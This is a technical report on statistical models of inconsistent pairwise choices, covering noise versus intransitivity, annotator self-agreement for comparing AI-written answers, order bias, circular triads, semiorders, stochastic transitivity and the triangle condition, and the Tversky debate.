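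A preference between two lotteries could shift several times within a minute when the choice is close, although this explanation seems a little strained. But fluctuating valuations cannot explain why subjects bought the coin. At the moment of choice, the coin is worth the average of the two observed utilities minus the fee. This is always less than the higher of the two utilities, so a person who follows her observed utilities would never buy the coin. Some of the purchases may have been errors, since 8 per cent of subjects bought the coin in a question where one lottery was clearly better.

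Another difficulty for the Gaussian model is that it predicts fewer reversals as the utility gap grows relative to σ. One question offered a choice between a sure 17 tokens and a lottery paying 17 or 18 with equal chances, a difference in expected value of half a token. At most 6 per cent of subjects were inconsistent. Another offered a choice between a lottery paying 38 tokens on three faces of a die and 77 on the fourth, and one paying 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. The difference in expected value was 7.25 tokens, more than 14 times as large, yet at least a third of subjects were inconsistent. Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in expected utility explained little of the contrast between hard questions and the rest.

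Thurstone's full law, which allows correlated errors, can explain part of this. A sure 17 tokens and a lottery paying 17 or 18 are almost identical, so whatever makes one look attractive should do the same for the other. If the errors on the two options have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 1.41σ to 0.14σ, and a tiny gap in utility becomes easy to detect. The assumption of independent errors with one common σ fails here, but a more flexible Gaussian model might still fit the data.

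The estimates of utility were also crude. Agranov and Ortoleva inferred each subject's attitude to risk from a single investment decision, and they had to treat 30 of the 78 usable subjects as indifferent to risk because those subjects invested everything. Errors in the estimated utility gaps would make the gaps look less important than they are.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) raises a related problem with studies that attribute inconsistency to the difficulty of a comparison. These studies often pool different subjects' choices and treat them as one representative person's. If the subjects have different preferences, the pooled data can violate standard models of random choice even when all comparisons are equally hard. Agranov and Ortoleva's reversal rates avoid this problem because they compare each subject only with herself.

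A replication suggests that noise and deliberate randomisation both play a part. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli used the same design and recorded how subjects moved the mouse towards their chosen lottery. A more curved path indicates more conflict between the options. They found that 84 per cent of participants answered inconsistently when the repeats were spaced apart, and 65 per cent did so when the repeats were consecutive. In consecutive repeats, the path was much straighter after the first answer, which is consistent with subjects making a plan and then carrying it out.

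When questions were repeated at a distance, the average curvature stayed the same from one repeat to the next. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as deliberate balancing across trials, but it is weaker evidence, because independent draws from an unchanging distribution would also leave the average unchanged. At a distance, 24 per cent of their participants were also inconsistent on questions where one lottery was at least as good as the other in every outcome and better in some. These reversals look like errors, because there is no reason to hedge by choosing the worse lottery.

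The order of the answers could help separate the two explanations. If the noise is drawn afresh for each answer, each answer is independent of the one before, whereas someone who balances her choices will tend to switch to y after choosing x. If x and y are equally good and we ask four times, fresh draws produce an even split with probability 3/8, while someone aiming for an even split will produce one every time.

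### Self-agreement and agreement between annotators

An annotator who compares two AI-written answers usually has no lottery to hedge, so deliberate randomisation is probably less of a concern, although the follow-up experiments are a reason not to dismiss it. We can measure her noise in the same way, by showing her the same pairs twice and recording her self-agreement, which is the share of repeated pairs on which she makes the same choice both times. If the noise is drawn independently each time, the probability that she agrees with herself on a given pair is 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she chooses the first answer.

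Agreement between annotators is different from an annotator's agreement with herself. If half of the annotators prefer the shorter of two answers with probability 0.95 and the other half prefer it with probability 0.05, each annotator disagrees with herself only 9.5 per cent of the time, but two annotators picked at random disagree half the time. If we treated their pooled answers as one person's, we would conclude that this person was choosing at random.

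There is a simple relationship between the two rates. Suppose that p varies across annotators with mean p̄ and variance s². Two answers from different annotators disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). For two answers from the same annotator, we average 2p(1 − p) over annotators. The average of p² is p̄² + s², so the result is

2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2s².

Annotators therefore disagree with each other more often than with themselves, by exactly 2s². In the example, s² = 0.45² = 0.2025, so 2s² = 0.405. Subtracting this from the 0.50 rate of disagreement between annotators leaves 0.095, which matches the 9.5 per cent rate at which they disagree with themselves.

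For a less extreme case, suppose that annotators agree with themselves 80 per cent of the time and with each other 65 per cent of the time on a pair. The difference of 0.15 implies that p has a variance of 0.075 across annotators, or a standard deviation of about 0.27. Noise in individual answers would explain 20 points of the 35 per cent disagreement between annotators, and lasting differences between people would explain the other 15. We could not calculate this split from agreement between annotators alone.

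Those lasting differences may not all be differences in taste, because a lasting misreading of the instructions also contributes to s². Self-agreement measures only the noise that changes between her two answers.

Memory can also inflate the agreement between the two answers. If she recognises the pair and recalls her first answer, we learn little from the second. Camerer's results suggest separating the two presentations by many other comparisons, and it also seems wise not to tell her that pairs will repeat.

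### Bias towards the first option

People may also favour whichever option they see first. Suppose that being first adds a fixed bonus β to an option's observed utility. The probability that she chooses x then depends on the order:

- With x first, p₁ = Φ( (u(x) − u(y) + β) / (√2 σ) ).
- With y first, p₂ = Φ( (u(x) − u(y) − β) / (√2 σ) ).

If we always show x first, repeating the comparison doesn't reveal order bias. Someone who always picks the first option without reading either would agree with herself perfectly, but she would contradict herself every time if we swapped the order for the second presentation. Order bias can therefore violate asymmetry even without noise. When σ = 0, a person with order bias β contradicts herself after the swap whenever the utility gap is smaller than β.

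Swapping the order also lets us tell bias from noise. When her two answers disagree after a swap, she has either chosen the first-shown option both times, with probability p₁(1 − p₂), or the second-shown option both times, with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. If there is no bias, p₁ = p₂ and the two kinds of contradiction are equally likely, whereas bias makes one more likely than the other. So we can count each kind and test whether they split evenly, as we would test whether a coin is fair.

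For options a and b in the running example, a bonus of β = 0.5 gives p₁ = 0.856 and p₂ = 0.638. She chooses the first-shown option both times with probability 0.310 and the second-shown option both times with probability 0.092, so about 77 per cent of her contradictions come from choosing the first-shown option twice.

Comparing overall reversal rates with and without a swap is a much weaker test, because the two rates always differ by (p₁ − p₂)², which is small unless the bias is large. In the example, two answers disagree with probability 0.402 if we swap the order and 0.354 if we keep it fixed, averaged over the two possible orders.

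With enough repeats in both orders, we can also estimate the bias and the utility gap separately. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals p₁ and p₂. Their average is the utility gap divided by √2 σ, and half their difference is β divided by √2 σ. In the example, z₁ = 1.061 and z₂ = 0.354, so the average is 0.707 and half the difference is 0.354. Multiplying each by √2 recovers the gap of 1 and the bonus of 0.5. If we had always shown a first, we would have estimated the gap at 1.5.

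Camerer randomised which gamble appeared on the left, and his students chose the one on the right in 50.77 per cent of 4,103 choices, which is well within chance. Opposite biases in different students could cancel out in this figure. But students who saw the repeated pair with the sides swapped did not reverse significantly more often than the others, and opposite biases would not cancel in that comparison, because (p₁ − p₂)² is positive whichever side a student favours. The comparison could still miss a small bias, but a preference for one side of the page doesn't seem to explain much of the 31.6 per cent. In Agranov and Ortoleva's distant repeats, the three presentations looked identical, so a fixed bias towards one position could only have made their subjects more consistent.

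## Cycles and failures of negative transitivity

A person can violate negative transitivity, which concerns three options, by answering three different questions once each. Asymmetry concerns a single pair, so a person can violate it only when a question is repeated.

### One forced answer per pair

Suppose we ask a person about every pair of options exactly once, and she has to name the better one each time. If she did not say x is better than y, she said y is better than x.

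In this design, negative transitivity fails exactly when there is a cycle. It fails if she states x ≻ y but, for some third option z, states neither x ≻ z nor z ≻ y. Since she had to answer both questions, she must have stated y ≻ z and z ≻ x, which form a cycle with x ≻ y. Conversely, if she states x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x, she has stated neither x ≻ z nor z ≻ y, so negative transitivity fails.

Cycles can also be longer, such as a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ d, d ≻ a, but if every pair has an answer, we don't need to search for them separately. In this example, if she said c ≻ a, then a, b and c form a cycle of three. If she said a ≻ c, then a, c and d do. The same step shortens any cycle of more than three options by at least one option, so if no three options form a cycle, there are no cycles.

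### The probability of a cycle

Three options can form a cycle in two directions. With fresh draws the three answers are independent, so we multiply within each direction and add the two results:

P(cycle) = P(a ≻ b) P(b ≻ c) P(c ≻ a) + P(b ≻ a) P(c ≻ b) P(a ≻ c).

If the utilities are equal, each direction has probability 1/8 and the total is 1/4. For the running example (utilities 2, 1 and 0, σ = 1) the sum is

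0.760² × 0.079 + 0.240² × 0.921 = 0.045 + 0.053 = 0.098.

The second direction is slightly more likely than the first, even though it contains two wrong answers rather than one, because mistakes between neighbouring options are common and c seldom beats a.

| σ | Probability that a, b and c form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.241 |

The probability approaches 1/4 as the noise grows, and no choice of utilities can push it higher. To see why, label the options so that u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c), and write p, q and s for the probabilities of a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ≻ c. The cycle probability is

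pq(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − q)s = pq − s(p + q − 1).

Both p and q are at least one half, so p + q − 1 is not negative and a larger s makes a cycle less likely. The gap between a and c is at least as large as the gap between a and b, so s is at least p. Setting s = p gives an upper limit of p(1 − p) on the probability of a cycle, and this limit is never more than 1/4. Independent Gaussian noise with one common σ therefore cannot explain someone who reliably cycles more than a quarter of the time.

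A cycle also requires all three options to be fairly close in utility. Suppose a and b are equally good and c is worse, and let q be the probability that c loses a comparison with either one. In a cycle, c beats one and loses to the other, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The comparison between a and b must then go the way that completes the cycle, which has probability 1/2. The probability of a cycle is therefore q(1 − q), which is 0.182 if c is one σ worse, 0.072 if two and 0.017 if three. Contradictory answers about a single pair require only two close options, so a set of options that come in close pairs, with wide gaps between the pairs, will produce many reversals on repeated questions but hardly any cycles.

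*Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* describes an earlier hypothesis that cycles depend on how far apart the options are, and tests whether they come from particular options instead. It uses three questionnaires of 190 comparisons each (the number of pairs that 20 options form). The two explanations are hard to separate in the Gaussian model, because an option close to many others on the scale will take part in more cycles than one that stands alone.

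### Counting circular triads

With n options there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. If all the options are equally good, each triple forms a cycle with probability 1/4, so on average a quarter of them do. This average holds even though many triples share a comparison, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

| Options | Triples | Average number of cycles | Largest possible number | Probability of no cycle |
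|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.117 |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 14 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 285 | 330 | practically 0 |

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, measured a judge's consistency by the number of these cycles of three, known as circular triads. We can calculate this number from each option's number of wins alone. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with w wins beats both rivals in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so summing this over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the rest are circular. For example, if four options win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so two of the four triples are circular. The number of circular triads is highest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible.

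Kendall's coefficient of consistency, ζ, rescales the count:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triads) / (largest possible number).

The coefficient ζ equals 1 when the choices form a perfect ranking and 0 when they contain as many circular triads as possible. Someone who answers at random scores 3/(n + 1) on average when the number of options n is odd, which is 0.75 for three options, 0.5 for five and 0.375 for seven. A ζ of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing in a study with five options, but it is far above the guessing average of 0.14 in a study with twenty.

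The coefficient can also make a noisy judge look more accurate than she is. If seven options are spaced one σ apart, she gets each neighbouring pair wrong with probability 0.24. On average she gives about 1.9 wrong answers out of 21, but only 0.8 of the 35 triads are circular and ζ is about 0.94. Most of her mistakes are between neighbours, and reversing two neighbours in an otherwise perfect set of answers swaps their places in the ranking without creating a cycle.

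Reversing one answer between two options that are k places apart in a perfect ranking creates k − 1 circular triads, one for each option between them. If she wrongly prefers the worst of seven options to the best, that slip creates five. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, preferred to count inconsistent responses, which means finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of her answers and counting those disagreements. The slip then counts as one. He remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith had offered only simplicity and convenience as reasons for using triads as the unit. Slater's count is easier to interpret if we think of noise as occasional wrong answers. Like the triad count, though, it doesn't detect a swap of neighbours, and with many options, finding the best ranking is much harder than counting wins.

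Software for the circular-triad test usually compares the count with the number expected from completely random choice. One such function is in the statistics language R. According to its help page, R Documentation's *circular*, the chi-square approximation is available only for more than four options and may be incorrect for fewer than eight, but the function can simulate the p-value instead. A small p-value means that she was probably not guessing on every question, but her answers can still contain a lot of noise, as the example with seven options shows.

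### Asking each pair several times

Once we repeat questions, her answers no longer form a single relation, and we have to decide what "she prefers x to y" means. The most literal choice is to count every answer, so we write x R y if she preferred x to y at least once.

The table gives the probability that R breaks each condition under fresh draws, for three equally good options and for the running example.

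| Times we ask each pair | Equal options: asymmetry fails | Equal options: negative transitivity fails | a, b, c: asymmetry fails | a, b, c: negative transitivity fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.219 | 0.655 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.074 | 0.839 | 0.054 |

The figures for asymmetry follow from the reversal formula for a single pair. When two options are equally good, two answers comparing them agree half the time. All three pairs are therefore free of contradictions with probability 1/8, and at least one pair has a contradiction with probability 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

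Negative transitivity fails if x R y holds but neither x R z nor z R y does. This means that x beat y at least once, z beat x every time, and y beat z every time.

Let h = (1/2)^m be the probability that a given option wins all m comparisons with an equally good rival. There are six ways to assign three options to the roles of y, z and x, and the third pair has mixed answers with probability 1 − 2h. In addition, all three pairs can be unanimous and form a cycle, in one of two directions. The total is

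6h²(1 − 2h) + 2h³.

With two answers per pair h is 1/4, and the formula gives 0.1875 + 0.03125 = 0.219.

If we ask about each pair once, only negative transitivity can fail. If we ask many times, asymmetry almost certainly fails when the options are close, but negative transitivity almost never does. With five answers per pair and equal options, asymmetry fails with probability above 0.999 and negative transitivity with probability below 0.006.

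Repeating the questions can eliminate failures of negative transitivity without making a person more consistent. As her answers accumulate, R comes to hold in both directions for every pair. It then satisfies negative transitivity trivially, because there is no pair for which R fails, but it is also full of cycles. Cycles and failures of negative transitivity are therefore no longer equivalent once questions are repeated. A researcher who tests only for one of them could make the same person look orderly or disorderly by changing the number of repeats.

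### Majority and unanimous answers

We could instead say that she prefers x to y if she chose x in most of the repeats. This majority relation is always asymmetric. With an odd number of repeats there are no ties, so the relation breaks negative transitivity only by forming a cycle, as with a single answer. In the running example, repetition soon removes most of the cycles.

| Times we ask each pair | Majority gives the true order a, b, c | Majority forms a cycle |
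|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.718 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 0.919 | 0.002 |

As the number of repeats grows, the share of answers in favour of x approaches the choice probability, which is above one half exactly when u(x) > u(y). The majority relation therefore converges to the true order, with two exceptions. If the options are exactly equal, each majority is equally likely to favour either option, and the probability of a cycle stays at 1/4 however often we ask. If her errors are drawn once and stay the same across repeats, she gives the same answer every time, and the probability of recovering the true order stays at 0.536.

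A more cautious rule counts x as preferred to y, written x U y, only if she chose x every time. U is always asymmetric, because x and y cannot both win every comparison. By definition, x U y holds exactly when y R x does not. Negative transitivity is ordinary transitivity applied to "is not better than", so R satisfies it exactly when U is transitive. The probabilities 0.250, 0.219 and 0.074 for equal options are therefore also the probabilities that U violates ordinary transitivity.

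U breaks negative transitivity much more often, and usually without a cycle. With two answers per pair and equal options, it satisfies the condition only in the following cases:

- No pair is unanimous (probability 0.125).
- One option is above or below the other two, which have mixed answers between them (0.188).
- All three pairs are unanimous and form a ranking (0.094).

These probabilities add up to 0.406, so negative transitivity fails with probability 0.594. Cycles account for only 0.031 of that. For a, b and c in the running example, the probability of a failure rises from 0.098 with one answer per pair to 0.273 with two and 0.396 with three.

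In the typical failure, she chooses a over c every time but gives mixed answers about a and b, and about b and c. With five repeats, this pattern alone has probability 0.37 in the running example. If we read the mixed answers as "no preference", she seems to distinguish a from c but neither of them from b. If we keep adding repeats, her answers about a and c will eventually be mixed too, and U will end up empty. An empty relation satisfies both conditions but gives no information about her utilities.

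### Luce's threshold model

The same pattern can occur without randomness. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected to the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, because that assumption requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, made the same point about the standard economic theory of choice.

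In Luce's coffee example, a person prefers one cube of sugar to five. She tries 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the cup before it. She can't taste the difference between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which has five cubes.

With δ for the just noticeable difference, Luce's rule is

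x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

This relation is asymmetric, because u(x) and u(y) cannot each exceed the other by more than δ. It is also transitive, because if x is more than δ above y, and y is more than δ above z, then x is more than 2δ above z. Negative transitivity, however, can fail. If a, b and c have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the threshold is 1.5, she states a ≻ c but neither a ≻ b nor b ≻ c, which violates the condition. With a threshold below 1 she would state all three preferences, and with a threshold of 2 or more she would state none. In either case, asymmetry and negative transitivity would both hold.

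Violations occur only when x and y are at most 2δ apart, because z can break the condition for x ≻ y only if it is within δ of both. In the coffee example, if the threshold is half a cube and her liking falls steadily with each extra cube, no third cup can break the condition for two cups that differ by more than a whole cube.

A fixed threshold also implies that if x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y (or both), because the utility gaps from x to w and from z to y add up to more than 2δ. Similarly, if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then for every fourth option w, x ≻ w or w ≻ z (or both), because the gaps from x to w and from w to z add up to more than 2δ. Luce called asymmetric relations with these two properties semiorders, and a utility function with a fixed threshold can represent any semiorder on a finite set of options. A person's preferences can contradict this model. For example, someone who prefers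 x to y and z to w, but has no preference between x and w or between z and y, does not have one threshold for all four options.

Thresholds and noise are closely related nonetheless. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the just noticeable difference as the smallest increase that people notice with a certain threshold probability. We can apply this idea to the Gaussian model by recording x ≻ y only if she chooses x in more than a share t of a very large number of repeats. The choice probability exceeds t exactly when

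u(x) − u(y) > √2 σ Φ⁻¹(t),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is Luce's model with the right-hand side as δ. With t = 0.8 and σ = 1 the threshold is 1.19, so in the running example we would record a ≻ c and nothing else. With t = 0.5 the threshold is zero and we are back to the majority relation, which recovers the true order.

The raw answers still differ if we allow people to say "no difference". Someone with a true threshold gives the same answer about a and b each time, while the noisy person names a on some occasions and b on others. If we forbid "no difference", this contrast disappears, because the person with a threshold has to guess, and Benavoli and Azzimonti use the same Φ curve for her errors. Forcing her to choose can also make her preferences look much less orderly than they are. Suppose she tosses a fair coin whenever the gap is below her threshold of 1.5. She always prefers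 a to c, but she forms a cycle whenever the coins give b ≻ a and c ≻ b, which happens with probability 1/4. Gaussian noise produces cycles at that rate only when all three options are equally good.

### Missing comparisons

Most data sets contain only some of the possible pairs, and the gaps can look like violations. Suppose we ask someone only about a and b, and she says a ≻ b. The data then contain neither a ≻ c nor c ≻ b, so a program that treats "not recorded" as "not preferred" would wrongly report a failure of negative transitivity.

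A person may show no preference between two options because she finds them equally good or cannot tell them apart. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish two further cases, in which she has conflicting criteria (one laptop is faster and the other lighter) or does not yet know enough about her own needs to choose. If a preference is missing only because we never asked her to compare the options, its absence is not evidence about her preferences.

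Ties make inconsistency harder to measure, even when every pair has been compared. Iida, who applied Kendall and Babington Smith's test to the pairwise ratings in a decision method called the analytic hierarchy process, notes that the original test is for preference tables without ties and is harder to apply when ties occur. If a person prefers x to y but rates z equal to both, her ratings violate negative transitivity, but a count of circular triads misses the violation because x, y and z don't form one.

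When some pairs haven't been compared, a better test is whether we could fill in the missing answers so that all the answers are consistent. If every recorded answer is a strict preference, we can do this exactly when the recorded answers contain no cycle of any length. Without a cycle, some option loses none of its recorded comparisons. We can rank that option first, remove it, and repeat until we have ranked every option.

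When some pairs are never compared, we have to look for cycles longer than three. Suppose she says a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ d and d ≻ a, and we never ask about a and c or about b and d. No ranking fits her answers, but the number of circular triads is zero because no triple has all three of its pairs compared.

Incomplete data can hide inconsistency very effectively. Benavoli and Azzimonti's simulated woman compares 19 of the 120 possible pairs of room temperatures. Only four of the 560 triples of temperatures have answers for all three pairs, so the other 556 could not have shown a circular triad however noisy she was. In their threshold version of the example, she reports no noticeable difference between 15 °C and 19 °C, or between 19 °C and 21 °C. A preference between 15 °C and 21 °C would break negative transitivity, but the data do not include that pair. (Her true utilities put the two within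 the threshold, so she would have reported no difference there as well.)

We may still be able to estimate her utilities when an answer is missing. Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, proved that a scale can be fitted even when much of the data is missing. Benavoli and Azzimonti's first model, which assumes consistent preferences, was inconclusive between 20 °C and 18 °C after 19 comparisons. After 40, it gave a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20 °C, although neither data set included that pair.

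## Telling noise from preferences that are really inconsistent

A single contradiction or cycle is weak evidence of inconsistent preferences, because noise alone often produces one. Stronger evidence comes from asking each question many times and estimating the choice probabilities. The Gaussian model allows only some combinations of these probabilities, so if someone's answers reliably fall outside them, the model's noise alone can't explain the inconsistency.

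### What Gaussian noise cannot disturb

However large σ is, noise makes a person choose the worse option less than half of the time, because the difference between two observed utilities is Gaussian and centred on the true gap. This remains true if the errors are correlated, have unequal standard deviations, or include pair-specific errors, since these change the spread of the difference but not its centre.

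Choice probabilities are therefore transitive in a sense, even when single answers are not. This property, called stochastic transitivity, has three forms. Suppose that x is chosen over y at least half of the time, and y over z at least half of the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x ≻ z) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(x ≻ z) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z).
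- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x ≻ z) to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

The running example, with probabilities 0.760, 0.760 and 0.921, satisfies the strong form. If the first two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.9, a P(x ≻ z) of 0.8 would satisfy only the moderate and weak forms, and a value of 0.6 would satisfy only the weak form.

With independent errors and one common σ, the strong form always holds. Since x beats y at least half of the time, u(x) is at least u(y), and for the same reason u(y) is at least u(z). The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps:

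u(x) − u(z) = [u(x) − u(y)] + [u(y) − u(z)].

Neither part is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each part. We get the choice probabilities by dividing all three gaps by √2 σ and applying Φ, which is increasing, so P(x ≻ z) is at least as large as each of the other two probabilities. The proof works with any increasing function in place of Φ, so it also covers the Bradley–Terry model.

### Unequal variances

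The proof fails if some options are noisier than others. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats, x, y and z, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. She has visited x and y, so her errors about them have a standard deviation of only 0.2. She has seen z only in a blurred photograph, and her error about it has a standard deviation of 3. Then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.2² + 0.2²)) = Φ(1.77) = 0.96,

P(y ≻ z) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.2² + 3²)) = Φ(0.17) = 0.57,

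P(x ≻ z) = Φ(1 / √(0.2² + 3²)) = Φ(0.33) = 0.63.

The strong form would require P(x ≻ z) to be at least 0.96. A researcher who tested it would conclude that her preferences are inconsistent, even though her utility for each flat is fixed and the noise is Gaussian.

The moderate form does hold here, and it holds for any standard deviations. Write s_xy for the standard deviation of v_x − v_y, and similarly for the other pairs. Let k be the smaller of the two ratios

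[u(x) − u(y)] / s_xy and [u(y) − u(z)] / s_yz.

Each gap is then at least k times its standard deviation, so the whole gap from x to z is at least k(s_xy + s_yz). Since v_x − v_z is the sum of v_x − v_y and v_y − v_z, and the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, s_xz is at most s_xy + s_yz. The ratio of the gap to its standard deviation is therefore at least k for x and z, so P(x ≻ z) is at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities. This argument doesn't assume that the errors are independent, so the result also covers Thurstone's full law, which allows correlated errors.

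Pair-specific errors can violate even the moderate form if they are much larger for some pairs than for others. Suppose three options have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the difference in observed utility has a standard deviation of 1 for each neighbouring pair but 10 for the outer pair. The probability of preferring the option with higher utility is then 0.841 for each neighbouring pair and 0.579 for the outer pair, which satisfies only the weak form.

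### The triangle condition

A further condition does not depend on a fixed utility at all. Consider the three statements x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x. No ranking makes all three true, because together they form a cycle, so at most two of them can hold at once. If we draw a ranking at random, the average number of true statements is therefore at most 2. This average is also the sum of the three probabilities, so

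P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ x) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle condition. Any distribution of rankings satisfies it, including the rankings that a single draw of Gaussian noise produces. Fresh draws can produce cyclic answers, but they also satisfy the condition because they give each pair the same choice probability as a single draw. The sum is 0.760 + 0.760 + 0.079 = 1.60 in the running example and 1.90 for the three flats. The example with unequal pair-specific errors has a sum of 2.10, which violates the condition.

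Neither the triangle condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Do large language models rank moral values?* If x always beats y, y always beats z, and x beats z half of the time, weak stochastic transitivity holds but the triangle condition fails, because the sum is 2.5. The Triangle condition holds, with a sum of 1.8, when x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x each with probability 0.6, but these probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity. They also note that with up to five options, satisfying the triangle conditions for every triple guarantees that some mixture of rankings fits the probabilities. With more options, there are further conditions to check.

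The table shows which conditions each kind of noise guarantees. The last row gives the share of all possible probabilities for three pairs that satisfy each condition, as a rough measure of how strict it is.

| Source of variation | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian errors, one σ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gaussian errors with unequal variances or correlations | no | yes | yes | yes |
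| The same, plus unequal pair-specific errors | no | no | yes | no |
| Any mixture of rankings | no | no | no | yes |
| Share of possible probabilities that pass | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Violating the strong form is therefore evidence only against noise with equal variances. Violating the weak form is evidence against every Gaussian model with fixed utilities, and violating the triangle condition is evidence against every mixture of rankings. If someone violates both the weak form and the triangle condition, neither Gaussian noise around fixed utilities nor a changing ranking can explain her choices.

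### Majority cycles without noise

In the earlier example of Condorcet's paradox, three annotators with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b produced a majority cycle. Two-thirds of the annotators hold each preference in the cycle, so the pooled shares break the weak form without any noise. The three shares sum to exactly 2, the most the triangle condition allows.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Condorcet later formalised it, and in 1954 Kenneth May extended it to random preferences.

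If everyone's utilities vary around a common average according to a Gaussian distribution, the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. A majority cycle requires a group divided into camps, the kind of split Thurstone warned about when he applied his law to groups.

One person can produce the same shares if her ranking changes. Suppose she judges flats by rent, size and location, and these criteria rank the flats in the same three ways as the annotators. If she uses one randomly chosen criterion for each comparison, each statement in the cycle has probability two-thirds. Her three answers then form a cycle a third of the time, whereas independent Gaussian noise produces cycles at most a quarter of the time.

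But suppose she considers all three criteria every time and picks the flat that wins on two of them. She then always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The sum is 3, and repeating the choices doesn't remove the cycle. This is a real inconsistency in the sense that no utility function, and no random choice among utility functions, describes her choices.

### How much evidence a breach needs

We observe only the frequencies of people's choices, not the probabilities, and frequencies can break a condition by chance. Suppose someone answers each of three questions 20 times, and her answers favour each statement in a cycle 12 times. These frequencies of 0.6 break the weak form. But someone with no preference between two options would choose a given one at least 12 times with probability 0.25, so the frequencies are hardly evidence that her preferences are really inconsistent.

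If each statement received 18 out of 20 answers, the evidence would be very strong. Under the weak form, at least one of the three statements must have a probability of one half or less. The chance of such a statement receiving 18 or more out of 20 answers is at most about 0.0002. Noise could still produce this result, but only through a very unlikely coincidence.

Most data sets fall between these extremes and cover many triples at once, so they need a formal test. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) presents one for the weak form. The usual tables for such tests do not apply directly, because the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the true probabilities may lie on its boundary, as they do when two options are equally good.

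All of these tests also assume that repeated answers are independent. If she answers from memory, a chance cycle will look reliable.

### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

The best-known claim that people have reliably intransitive preferences comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the source of the experiment with 10 pairs of gambles and 20 repeats. The pairs came from five gambles, ordered so that the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were at opposite ends of the series and the difference was too large to ignore.

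This is Luce's threshold applied to one attribute instead of to the whole utility. Suppose a renter prefers the flat with the shorter commute, but treats commutes within five minutes of each other as equal and then takes the cheaper flat. Three flats have commutes of 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and the longer the commute, the cheaper the flat. She prefers the 25-minute flat to the 20-minute one and the 30-minute flat to the 25-minute one, because each is cheaper. But she prefers the 20-minute flat to the 30-minute one because its commute is ten minutes shorter, so her preferences form a cycle without any noise.

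Tversky found subjects whose choice frequencies violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way he had predicted. He had selected them because they showed some tendency towards this pattern in a preliminary session. This is a reasonable way to find out whether such people exist, but we can learn little from it about how common they are.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that breaking weak stochastic transitivity does not show that preferences are intransitive, because someone whose ranking changes from one question to the next can break it while holding a transitive ranking at every moment. They proposed testing instead whether choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings, which must satisfy the triangle condition. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that many of the data sets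 were consistent with transitive preferences.

Their argument is correct for the weak form, but it changes the hypothesis. Gaussian noise around a fixed utility cannot violate the weak form, so a reliable violation still refutes the model in this report. The violation does not show whether the person has no ranking at all or switches between several.

Michael Birnbaum objected that Regenwetter and his colleagues had fitted only the frequency of each answer and assumed that the answers were independent. Frequencies can hide cycles. Suppose someone answers the questions about a, b and c many times. In two-thirds of the rounds she states a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, and in the rest she states the opposite cycle. Each statement in the first cycle then has a frequency of two-thirds, as it did for the three consistent annotators. Her frequencies pass the triangle condition even though her answers form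 a cycle in every round.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses whole patterns of answers. Within one block of questions, a person has a fixed set of true preferences, which may or may not be transitive, and each question has its own error rate e. The researcher asks every question twice in the block and estimates its error rate from how often the two answers disagree, without any assumption about transitivity.

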